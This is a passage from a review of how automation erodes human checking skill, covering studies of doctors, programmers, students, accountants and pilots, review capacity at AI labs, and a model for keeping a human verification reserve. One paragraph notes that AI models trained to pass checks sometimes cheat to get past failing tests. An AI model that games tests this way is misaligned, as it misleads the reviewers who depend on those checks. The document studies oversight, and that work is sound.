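Both results could also be correct because the researchers tested the doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, perhaps sometimes on the same day, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital that stops using AI, but not one that uses it every day and relies on its doctors to notice what it misses.

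The two studies also counted different things. The Polish study counted an adenoma of any size. If its doctors mainly stopped noticing tiny ones, as the steady rate of advanced adenomas might suggest, the Norwegian measure would have missed a similar change.

The trial also doesn't show that AI is harmless to beginners. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average, and people at that stage usually improve with practice. No group trained entirely without AI, so we can't tell whether these doctors would have improved more without it. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

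A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection rate. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that examinations without AI found more of the large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. This isn't evidence of deskilling, because it concerns what doctors find while the software is on. But it is a reason not to rely on a single detection rate, which could stay level while people become better at finding minor problems and worse at finding serious ones. Similarly, if a library counted every corrected error equally, a cataloger who fixed more typos but missed more wrong headings might seem to be improving.

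### Programmers learning something new

All of these doctors could already do colonoscopies. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps them with the work that would normally teach it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, working out what code did and understanding concepts.

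The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on finding errors, the skill they would most need to check a machine's code. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison, so it is only suggestive, but they offer a plausible reason for the gap. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, compared with one error for the median programmer with AI.

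Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group at work and sorted almost all of them by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
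| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who asked for explanations or thought about concepts learned much more than those who handed over the work. The first and last rows are especially worth comparing because both groups let the assistant write the code, but the last row describes only two people. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been better at learning to begin with. The random assignment shows that access to the assistant reduced learning in this setting, but not that telling the other programmers to ask for explanations would have raised their scores.

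Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, described the participants as "mostly junior," but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI did better on average at every level of experience, though some of these subgroups were tiny. Experienced people can therefore fail to learn something new in their own field when they use AI. An expert cataloger who let software apply the 2026 rules on form subdivisions might never learn them properly.

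The experiment lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight afterwards, and the programmers were told to work as fast as they could. They had less reason to learn Trio than people who needed it for their jobs, and those who fell behind might have caught up within a week of real work. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer agents can do the whole task with less user involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect that such agents would reduce learning further, but they didn't test any.

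The AI group reported learning less, and some said they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. People do not always judge themselves this accurately. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated their performance with simulated patients.

Arranging an unaided test was difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruiting platform and check screen recordings. If an organization sends its staff an online quiz and trusts them not to use AI, the scores may reflect the AI's ability instead of the staff's.

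### When students learn more

Experiments in education have found both losses and gains. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several that tested people after taking the AI away. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students who used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than those of students who had practiced without AI.

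In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that those who had used an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and most of the advantage remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, people who practiced responding with empathy while AI commented on their attempts improved by almost a full standard deviation.

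Other results were negative. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who asked for solutions. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

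The studies fit the explanation that people learn when they do the thinking themselves, and that AI can either replace that thinking or prompt more of it. Fan considers this a strong candidate but not established, because researchers randomly assigned the tools but didn't control how much thinking people did. In the experiments that linked learning to how people used AI, participants chose how to use it. Fan also finds no basis for saying that AI is eroding skills across a whole population, because the experiments are small and the companies with data on millions of users don't test what those users can do without AI.

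In the mathematics experiment, students' scores while using AI were a poor guide to how much they learned. Both chatbots raised practice scores, but only one lowered exam scores, so practice scores alone would not have revealed the harm. The cataloging tools that OCLC and the Library of Congress have tried propose a heading to the cataloger, so they are more like the chatbot that gave answers. Given the mathematics results, it would be worth testing a training version that asks a beginner what the introduction of *The Brethren in Moravia* is about and comments on the reply before showing any heading.

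### An accounting firm removes its software

Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when a firm withdrew a program after seven years. The unnamed firm provides accounting services in Northern Europe and has almost 1,000 employees. Its accountants track how clients' buildings, machines and other assets lose value. Tax rules and accounting rules treat this loss differently, so the accountants have to record the difference every year. In 2008 the firm bought software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports.

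The software worked very well, but in 2015 managers decided to replace it because they wanted all their accounting on one system. The new system lacked this function, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began to ask why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of rules. "We kind of didn't even know" that the old software had been doing it, one accountant said. The firm had to call in consultants from the company that made the software.

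This case shows all four ways of losing the ability to check. An experienced accountant had become unsure how to do the work. Two others joined the department around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points. The employee responsible for keeping up with the rules left soon after the managers' decision. While the software was in use, accountants also submitted its reports without checking them, and one pasted its suggested answers into replies to the tax agency.

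The firm had taken some precautions. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. The employee who kept up with the rules taught them in training sessions, but one colleague often stopped listening because the software already had the answers. Managers encouraged the others to attend outside courses but didn't require them to go or test their knowledge. These precautions would have looked adequate, and the reports were correct for seven years, so the managers had no reason to question them.

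Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it anymore, but the accountants still needed theirs because they were legally responsible for the reports all along. If the software had gone wrong in its fifth year, they would probably have been no better at noticing than they were after its removal. A defender of the software could still say that the mistake was to remove it, since clients had been getting accurate reports with less work. Part of the failure was also a poor handover, since the accountants would have known to record the missing differences if they had been given a list of everything the old software did.

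The researchers found the problem by accident during interviews about automation. They interviewed 16 people, some of them several times, but didn't test anyone's skills. They can't say how much the accountants knew in 2008, or how often other firms lose skills like this. The interviews show that the loss was reversible. The accountants studied the law and worked backwards from old files, and managers made training compulsory. By the middle of 2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The consultants and a head of department who still knew the work gave them help that a firm that had lost all its experts would not have had.

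### Lost skill or less effort

The Polish doctors may still have been able to find the growths they missed. To check, researchers could show them recorded examinations with known growths and tell them it was a test. If the doctors found as many as they would have before using AI, they had kept the skill but had been looking less carefully, and reminders might be enough. If they still missed the growths, they would need practice. The accountants had every reason to get their balance sheets right and still couldn't, so lack of effort doesn't explain their failure. We can't tell from the interviews how much they had forgotten and how much they had never learned.

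Never-skilling is the hardest effect to establish because it takes years. Shen and Tamkin have the strongest design for showing that AI reduced learning because they assigned its use at random, but a person who learns less in an hour may still learn the skill later. To establish never-skilling, researchers would have to follow beginners who trained with AI and beginners who trained without it until both groups were doing the job. The Norwegian trial lasted long enough to observe some learning, but it included only one kind of training.

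It is also unclear how far these results apply to catalogers, because the skills differ. A doctor searches a moving picture and can miss a growth by looking at the wrong part of the screen for a second. This is more like scanning a long batch of records for typos than deciding what a book is about, which a cataloger can do without hurrying.

Faulty code often fails when a programmer runs it, and the programmers without AI seem to have learned from these failures. Running the code doesn't catch every error, and Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who assume code is correct if it passes its tests. But catalogers get even less feedback. A catalog accepts "Moravian Church" for a book about Hutterites, so a beginner learns of the mistake only if a reviser or reader points it out. Because unrevised practice teaches beginners little, taking practice away from them could do less harm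 in cataloging than in programming, but taking away the reviser could do more harm.

The accountants' work was the most like subject cataloging. They had time to look things up, but they had to know rules that changed every year and recognize when a neat, plausible report was wrong. They also had the original figures to check against, as a cataloger has the book. But nobody tested the accountants, and the researchers with the best measurements studied skills that are less like a cataloger's.

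## How AI laboratories check AI work, and how far the comparison holds

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used a chat assistant for about half an hour. At the companies that build such assistants, AI now writes most of the code, and engineers mainly direct it and review its output. These engineers are in much the same position as catalogers who check copied records, but they have far more to check, and some of their mistakes would be harder to undo.

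### Who writes the code and who reads it

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's securities filing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share at over 80% in May 2026, counting only code merged into the company's main codebase. Before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

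The amount of code has also grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the filing puts the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times. Anthropic may not have counted the code the same way both times, and it warned that the earlier figure overstated the gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But reviewers have to read all those lines. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and can carefully review 400 lines an hour. Forty-five times as much code is 4,500 lines a day, which would take more than 11 hours to review.

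Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 90%, because an engineer can steer a change without writing any of it. Neither figure shows whether the engineer understood the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield make the same point in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) about Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. A person supervises, corrects and approves the work in those tasks, but the definition of "leads" doesn't require that person to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

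At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer does some of the reading, checking every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. This is valuable because very good engineers had missed those bugs. But the reviewer would still have missed the rest, and the test could include only bugs that somebody had eventually found.

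### What Anthropic's engineers said about their skills

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Those surveyed used Claude in about 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check, boring or unimportant.

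Some engineers worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, which depends on coding skills that may fade with overuse. One engineer was less concerned about coding unaided than about being able "to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about." Another explained that people who track down a difficult bug themselves learn how the whole system works, because they read a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug. Claude takes them straight to the problem, so they learn less.

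Experienced engineers thought they could supervise Claude because they had learned to program without it. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way," like something a talented junior engineer might suggest, and said it took experience to see the danger. The "Moravian Church" heading is a similar case in cataloging. A few engineers sometimes kept in practice by doing tasks by hand that they knew Claude could do.

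Others were not worried. One said they learned faster because Claude let them explore ideas more quickly. Another admitted their skills were fading but expected to recover them if necessary, as the accountants in Northern Europe did when their firm removed its software.

The interviews show that people who supervise AI every day take the problem seriously, but nobody tested how much skill they have lost. They answered under their own names in a study run by their employer, and people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The models they used are also now more than a year old. As engineers hand over more of the work, they get less practice, but they may also have fewer errors to find.

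### More code than people can review

The best evidence about review capacity comes from a software company, not an AI laboratory. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes join the main code.

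The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Its total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the change:

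| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed and commented on more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Reviewers also approved many more changes without comment. Such an approval may mean that the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong, or that they barely looked at it.

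The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the automated reviewers may have done a good job. But a company undoes a change only when somebody notices a serious problem, so these measures would miss hidden faults and code that will be hard to maintain. People also seem to have taken some care over the changes they did review. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

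Bodkin and colleagues found signs of less thorough review in public AI projects. By the second quarter of 2026, reviewers were writing fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, even on changes that showed no sign of AI use. People still formally reviewed about 80% of those changes, so the share of changes reviewed would not have revealed the decline. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, but the code may also have improved, or software may already have flagged the obvious mistakes.

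### Judging research proposals

Reviewers can often run code to see if it works, but they have no such test for whether an experiment is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

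The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of the pairs. Guessing would score 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would score 77%.

The gap is uncertain. Each model's score is based on only 92 pairs and could be off by about 10 percentage points. The human figure is an estimate that sometimes combines one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's for the second. When Baig and colleagues used only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. They had also chosen pairs on which people were likely to agree. Before the discussions, agreement among the researchers was only 53%, so experts judging ordinary proposals on their own would often disagree.

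A reader of the post about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had also made little effort. More time might have helped both. A more basic problem is that the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded. Catalogers also disagree about subjects, but they can settle some disputes by reading the book. Researchers may have to run the experiment, and even then they won't know how the rejected proposal would have turned out.

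### Is AI reducing junior hiring?

If laboratories and software companies stopped hiring beginners, they would eventually run out of experienced reviewers. It is hard to establish whether this is happening. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research, concludes that people's work should shift toward giving instructions and checking results. It finds support for this in experiments but very little sign of it so far in labor-market data. These findings don't show whether companies are hiring fewer junior programmers or, if they are, whether AI is the reason.

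A fall in junior hiring could also result from higher interest rates or from overhiring during the pandemic. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare beginners with experienced programmers at the same companies, and companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late. Library managers also had several reasons for hiring fewer catalogers in the 1990s, and a headcount alone could not separate those reasons.

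He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by about 27% for the lowest grade of engineers and 42% for senior engineers, but the difference could be due to chance. A company could still decide that senior engineers with AI no longer need junior colleagues.

Never-skilling could happen even with steady hiring. A new programmer who supervises AI from the first day counts as a junior hire, but may never learn what today's senior engineers learned by writing code. Senior engineers at Anthropic also said junior colleagues asked them fewer questions because they could ask Claude instead. One engineer thought the junior staff got better answers and learned faster this way. But senior engineers who hear fewer questions have fewer chances to discover what beginners have misunderstood.

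### Asking people to explain their work

Some institutions have started to check whether people understand the work they submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video of an author explaining the work. This makes it harder to submit a paper that no author understands, but authors can rehearse a video, and viewers can't interrupt with questions.

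Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter test for AI laboratories. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the auditors would ask how the work functions, why the team made it that way and how it could fail. The team could use AI to find files but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one person would have to give an adequate answer. If nobody could, the laboratory would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem.

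A fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a team doesn't understand a quarter of its work, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If it doesn't understand 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

No laboratory has tried the proposal. It would probably expose teams that approve work without reading it, but a person can explain a piece of work and still miss the mistake in it. A cataloger could explain how "Moravian Church" became an authorized heading without noticing that the book was about Hutterites. So the auditors would need to include some questions about work with known faults.

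Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will do this unilaterally, but that other measures to slow AI development would have to apply to the whole industry. Evaluators inside a company can see problems that its published reports leave out. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand AI's work.

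Few organizations have the expertise for this job, and most depend on the laboratories for access, which could make them reluctant to report bad news. Laboratories could also come to rely on these evaluators to notice errors, much as libraries relied on the Library of Congress, and stop maintaining the skill themselves.

### Where the comparison with cataloging holds

Beginners' work is disappearing in both fields. New employees at Anthropic often start with a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they receive a goal and work out how to reach it, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth solving. Claude can now do much of the work at the first two stages. Similarly, when libraries began sharing records, new catalogers lost the simple books they used to practice on.

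Both fields also rely on a small number of reviewers. He and colleagues cite a study in which AI-assisted programming left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. A software company could depend on a few senior engineers without knowing it, just as a hundred libraries could depend on the ten that report errors.

Finally, managers see the savings before they see any loss. The company that He and colleagues studied could count its extra pull requests every month, as a library can count the titles it catalogs. The company would take longer to discover that nobody understood an old part of its code. But a company that sees no losses may have none. For example, many librarians predicted a heavy burden when the Library of Congress stopped its series work, but that burden did not appear at Oregon State.

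AI laboratories have a stronger incentive than libraries to cut human review. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents automating AI development as the core of its business plan in its filing, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic has already described human code review as a bottleneck.

### Where it breaks down

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching an AI system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the person checking can recognize them, and what that person can do about them. Cataloging and AI development differ on all three.

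Some errors in code are easier to detect than a wrong subject heading, because the program crashes or fails a test. Others are harder to detect, because a cataloger can check a heading against the book and detailed written rules, while a researcher who wonders why a model behaves strangely may have no equivalent of either. Bodkin and colleagues would not require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, since nobody in the industry can reliably do so. Practicing the old methods could not preserve this skill, because people have never had it.

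The people who made shared records also had little reason to disguise their mistakes. AI training rewards models for passing checks, and models sometimes learn to pass them without doing the work properly. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which models cheated to get past failing tests. Reviewers are more likely to overlook errors of this kind, so the history of cataloging may make checking AI look easier than it is.

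Most cataloging errors are easy to correct once somebody notices them. Many coding errors are too, because engineers can undo the change. But a flaw in training code or data can end up in the finished model, and the laboratory may have to retrain the model to remove it. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that AI agents can delete files, expose private data or make unauthorized payments. A laboratory therefore has more reason than a library to keep skilled people, particularly to check changes that affect training and security.

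The change has also been much faster. Research libraries lost a quarter of their professional catalogers over eight years, while Claude went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's code to more than 90% in under two years. Nearly all of Anthropic's experienced engineers must therefore have learned to program without such help. If Bainbridge was right, we can predict little from their success at supervising Claude about how well people who learn with it will supervise it. But laboratories still have these engineers and can ask them to train others, which would be much harder after they had left.

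AI models are also improving much faster than shared records did. By the time today's beginners become senior engineers, the models may no longer make the errors that today's senior engineers learned to find.

### Could better checkers replace the old skills?

Most programmers no longer manage a computer's memory by hand, because programming languages do it for them. Some of Anthropic's engineers expect much of today's coding skill to become unnecessary in the same way. One argued that the worry about "getting rusty" assumes people will someday go back to coding as they did before AI.

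There is a serious counterargument to the worry about skill loss. Human checkers were never very reliable, even with typos, as Beall and Kafadar found, and Claude has already caught bugs that excellent engineers missed. New tools also don't always weaken skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. If automated checkers become better than people at finding every important kind of error, a company would gain little by paying people to keep up the old skills.

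Current models have not reached that point in all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the research organization's own tasks. None met its standard for an employee. But models will probably keep improving, so today's scores can't settle the argument, which also depends on whether the checker makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the work and from any other checkers.

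Suppose AI writes 1,000 faulty changes, and two automated checkers each catch 90% of the faults. The first misses 100. If the second checker's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it catches 90 of those, and 10 get through. But if the second checker is a copy of the same model, it might miss 80 of the 100. Each checker would still score 90% on its own, so you couldn't tell from their separate scores that they miss many of the same faults.

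Checkers can miss the same faults because they learned from the same data or received the same mistaken instructions. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said staff had little choice but to ask another copy of Astra, the company's model, to read Astra's output. This can work well, since a model may notice a mistake on a second reading, as a person often does. But repeated reviews by copies of one model are a weaker check than the same number of independent reviews, as with libraries that use the same checklist.

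The comparison with memory management is incomplete. Memory-management software follows fixed rules, which other people can test without knowing what each new program is for. Nobody has written comparable rules for what makes an experiment worthwhile or a change to a model's training safe. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody shows that such review is adequate.

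A laboratory can make its checks less alike by using models from different developers, along with ordinary software tests. It can also use human reviewers, but they are independent only if they form their own opinions. An engineer who approves Claude's code after asking Claude to explain it may be repeating Claude's mistake.

A skilled person could therefore be worth keeping even if the machines catch far more faults overall. In the example, someone who found 40 of the last 80 would catch only 4% of the original thousand but would halve the number that got through.

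## How much checking skill to keep, and how to measure it

Checking skill costs money to maintain and is hard to observe while automated checkers are working. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a way to decide how much checking skill an organization needs and to test whether it still has that much. The paper's mathematical model predicts that an organization with a better automated checker will often have a weaker human fallback, even if its managers act sensibly.

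### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

In the model, evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error comes from three sources: simple checks anyone can do, the automated checker, and the reviewers' expertise. More evidence from any of these sources helps catch more errors, usually with diminishing returns. If the checker already catches nearly everything, a skilled reviewer has little left to find.

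Reviewers lose some skill every period. The organization can restore it by having them do some routine work by hand or by training them separately, both of which cost money. Managers know that skills fade and that the checker is unavailable 20% of the time on average, and they choose the mix that minimizes the total cost of maintaining skill and of errors. When the checker improves, an hour of practice prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so managers pay for fewer hours.

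Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differed only in the quality of their checkers. Each had gone a long time without a breakdown.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

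People with no special training would detect 12.6% of the errors, so the organization with the best checker has lost most of its fallback. It still pays for a little training because, in the model, the first hours of training cost less than practice. A manager there could therefore truthfully report that the training program was still running, despite this loss.

The formula behind the table shows how little the lost skill seems to matter from day to day. While its checker works, the organization with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors. It would detect 99.9% if it had kept as much skill as the organization with the weakest checker. With the weakest checker, the same extra skill raises detection from 53% to 87%.

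The best checker is still worth buying. Over a long period that includes breakdowns, an organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During breakdowns alone, the figures are 41.3% and 23.0%. Managers who care only about the total should accept the weak fallback, unless errors during a breakdown are especially harmful or someone could time errors to coincide with one. Gan and Gan point out that a strategic attacker would choose the moment when the checker has just failed.

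Gan and Gan's numbers are all illustrative, not estimates from real organizations, and a period in their model could be a week or a year. Few libraries would tolerate software that was out of order a fifth of the time.

### When the prediction fails

The prediction depends on the checker doing some of the work a skilled person would otherwise do, but some tools make skill more valuable. For example, software that suggests three subject headings is most useful to a cataloger who can tell which one fits.

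Mathematically, there is also an exception in which a better checker may make skill worth more. It can occur when an organization tolerates false alarms on less than about 2.3% of correct work and detects fewer than half of the errors, because extra evidence can then have increasing returns. The exception doesn't apply if the checker and the simple checks together catch at least half of the errors without expert help.

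An organization can also avoid the decline if training fully replaces the lost practice, or if the skill hardly fades. But the model adds together the evidence from reviewers and the checker as if the two were independent, so it is too optimistic if both make the same mistakes, for instance because they rely on the same faulty reference work.

The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed. In cataloging, a change in the rules could make the checker fail without anyone noticing. Gan and Gan recommend testing the checker regularly on new cases from current work, because a falling score would reveal the failure.

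### Measuring the ability to check

Reviewers who flagged every record would catch every error, so a fair test has to count false alarms too. The hit rate is the share of faulty records that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct records that they flag by mistake. Gan and Gan combine them in a standard measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

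The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.64 for 5%. Someone who flags faulty and correct records equally often has a d′ of zero.

When sources of evidence are independent, their d′ squared values add. Gan and Gan therefore define the reviewers' capability, K, as their d′ squared without the checker minus the d′ squared of people who lack the special training. If a second, independent checker is still running, its d′ squared also counts toward the target.

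An organization that wants to detect a certain share of errors without its checker needs a minimum capability, K*. It needs more than that at the start of a breakdown if skill fades before new training takes effect:

K ≥ K* / q^(L−1)

Here q is the share of capability that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, K* is 1, reviewers lose 10% of their capability per period, and training takes four periods. The organization's existing capability has to last through the present decision and the next three, so it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or 1.372. If it starts with 1, it will have only 0.729 left by the fourth decision.

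A library needs less checking skill at the start of a breakdown if it already has trainees who will qualify during it, but not if it has only promised to begin training when something goes wrong.

### A cataloging department's reserve

Suppose a cataloging department uses software that flags doubtful subject headings, but wants its reviewers to be able to catch 70% of wrong headings if the software fails. To test them, it turns the software off and gives them a mix of correct records and records with planted errors, such as "Moravian Church" for a book about Hutterites. The reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors. They then rely on the software for a year, without practicing subject analysis, and catch 60% on a second test.

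| | First test | A year later | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| d′ | 2.49 | 1.90 | 2.17 |
| d′ squared | 6.18 | 3.60 | 4.71 |
| K, with a baseline of 0.25 | 5.93 | 3.35 | 4.46 |

The surviving share, q, is 3.35 / 5.93, or 0.565. If new training takes two years to count, the department needs a starting K of 4.46 / 0.565, or 7.9. It had only 5.93, even though its reviewers beat the target by ten points on the first test. They would have had to catch about 89% of the errors to have enough in reserve. At this rate of loss, they would drop below 70% after about six months.

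Even a starting K of 7.9 is too low for a department that checks records every day. With yearly periods, the rule covers only the start of the breakdown and a point one year later, but skill keeps fading through the second year. With monthly periods, the starting K would have to be about 13.3, which means catching 98% of errors. Few departments could manage that, so shortening the wait would be more practical. If the department could bring in a qualified cataloger within six months, its original skill would be just about enough.

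The calculation may also be too pessimistic. Reviewers who have to work without the software get practice, especially if somebody corrects them, and may lose less skill than they did while relying on it.

### How far to trust a test

If each test used 100 faulty and 100 correct records, each d′ would have a standard error of about 0.25, so the department's drop from 2.49 to 1.90 could be due to chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarms. If reviewers flag five of 100 correct records, their true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The reviewers may have become more reluctant to flag records without becoming worse at telling good headings from bad ones.

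The estimate of q is even weaker. Given these scores, reviewers could have kept as little as 28% of their capability or all of it, so the department could need a starting K anywhere from 4.5 to 16. With 400 correct records in each test, the drop would be too large to blame on chance, but q could still be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.9. One good result is not enough reason for a department to cut its training.

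Testing the software by itself can reveal automation bias. Suppose the software alone would catch 64% of the errors, at 5% false alarms. Its d′ squared is then about 4. Adding this to the reviewers' original 6.18 gives 10.18, so together they should catch about 94%. If they catch only 85%, the software is adding about 1 to d′ squared instead of 4. Either the software relies on much the same evidence as the reviewers, or the reviewers are deferring to it when it's wrong. This comparison works best if the software gives each record a score, because a pass or fail result discards some information.

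To find out whether the software causes the loss of skill, Gan and Gan propose introducing it to different teams in random order and testing everyone repeatedly. A library consortium could do this, using the libraries still waiting for the software as the comparison group. Nobody has yet run such a study.

### Which skills pilots lose

The evidence about pilots is better because researchers can test them in a simulator with the automation off. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well by hand, although only two ever practiced with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots how to move the controls.

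The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next without the navigation computer. On 5 of 32 altitude assignments, they strayed by more than 300 feet, and those five deviations averaged 4,686 feet. They also had trouble recognizing instrument failures after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was on.

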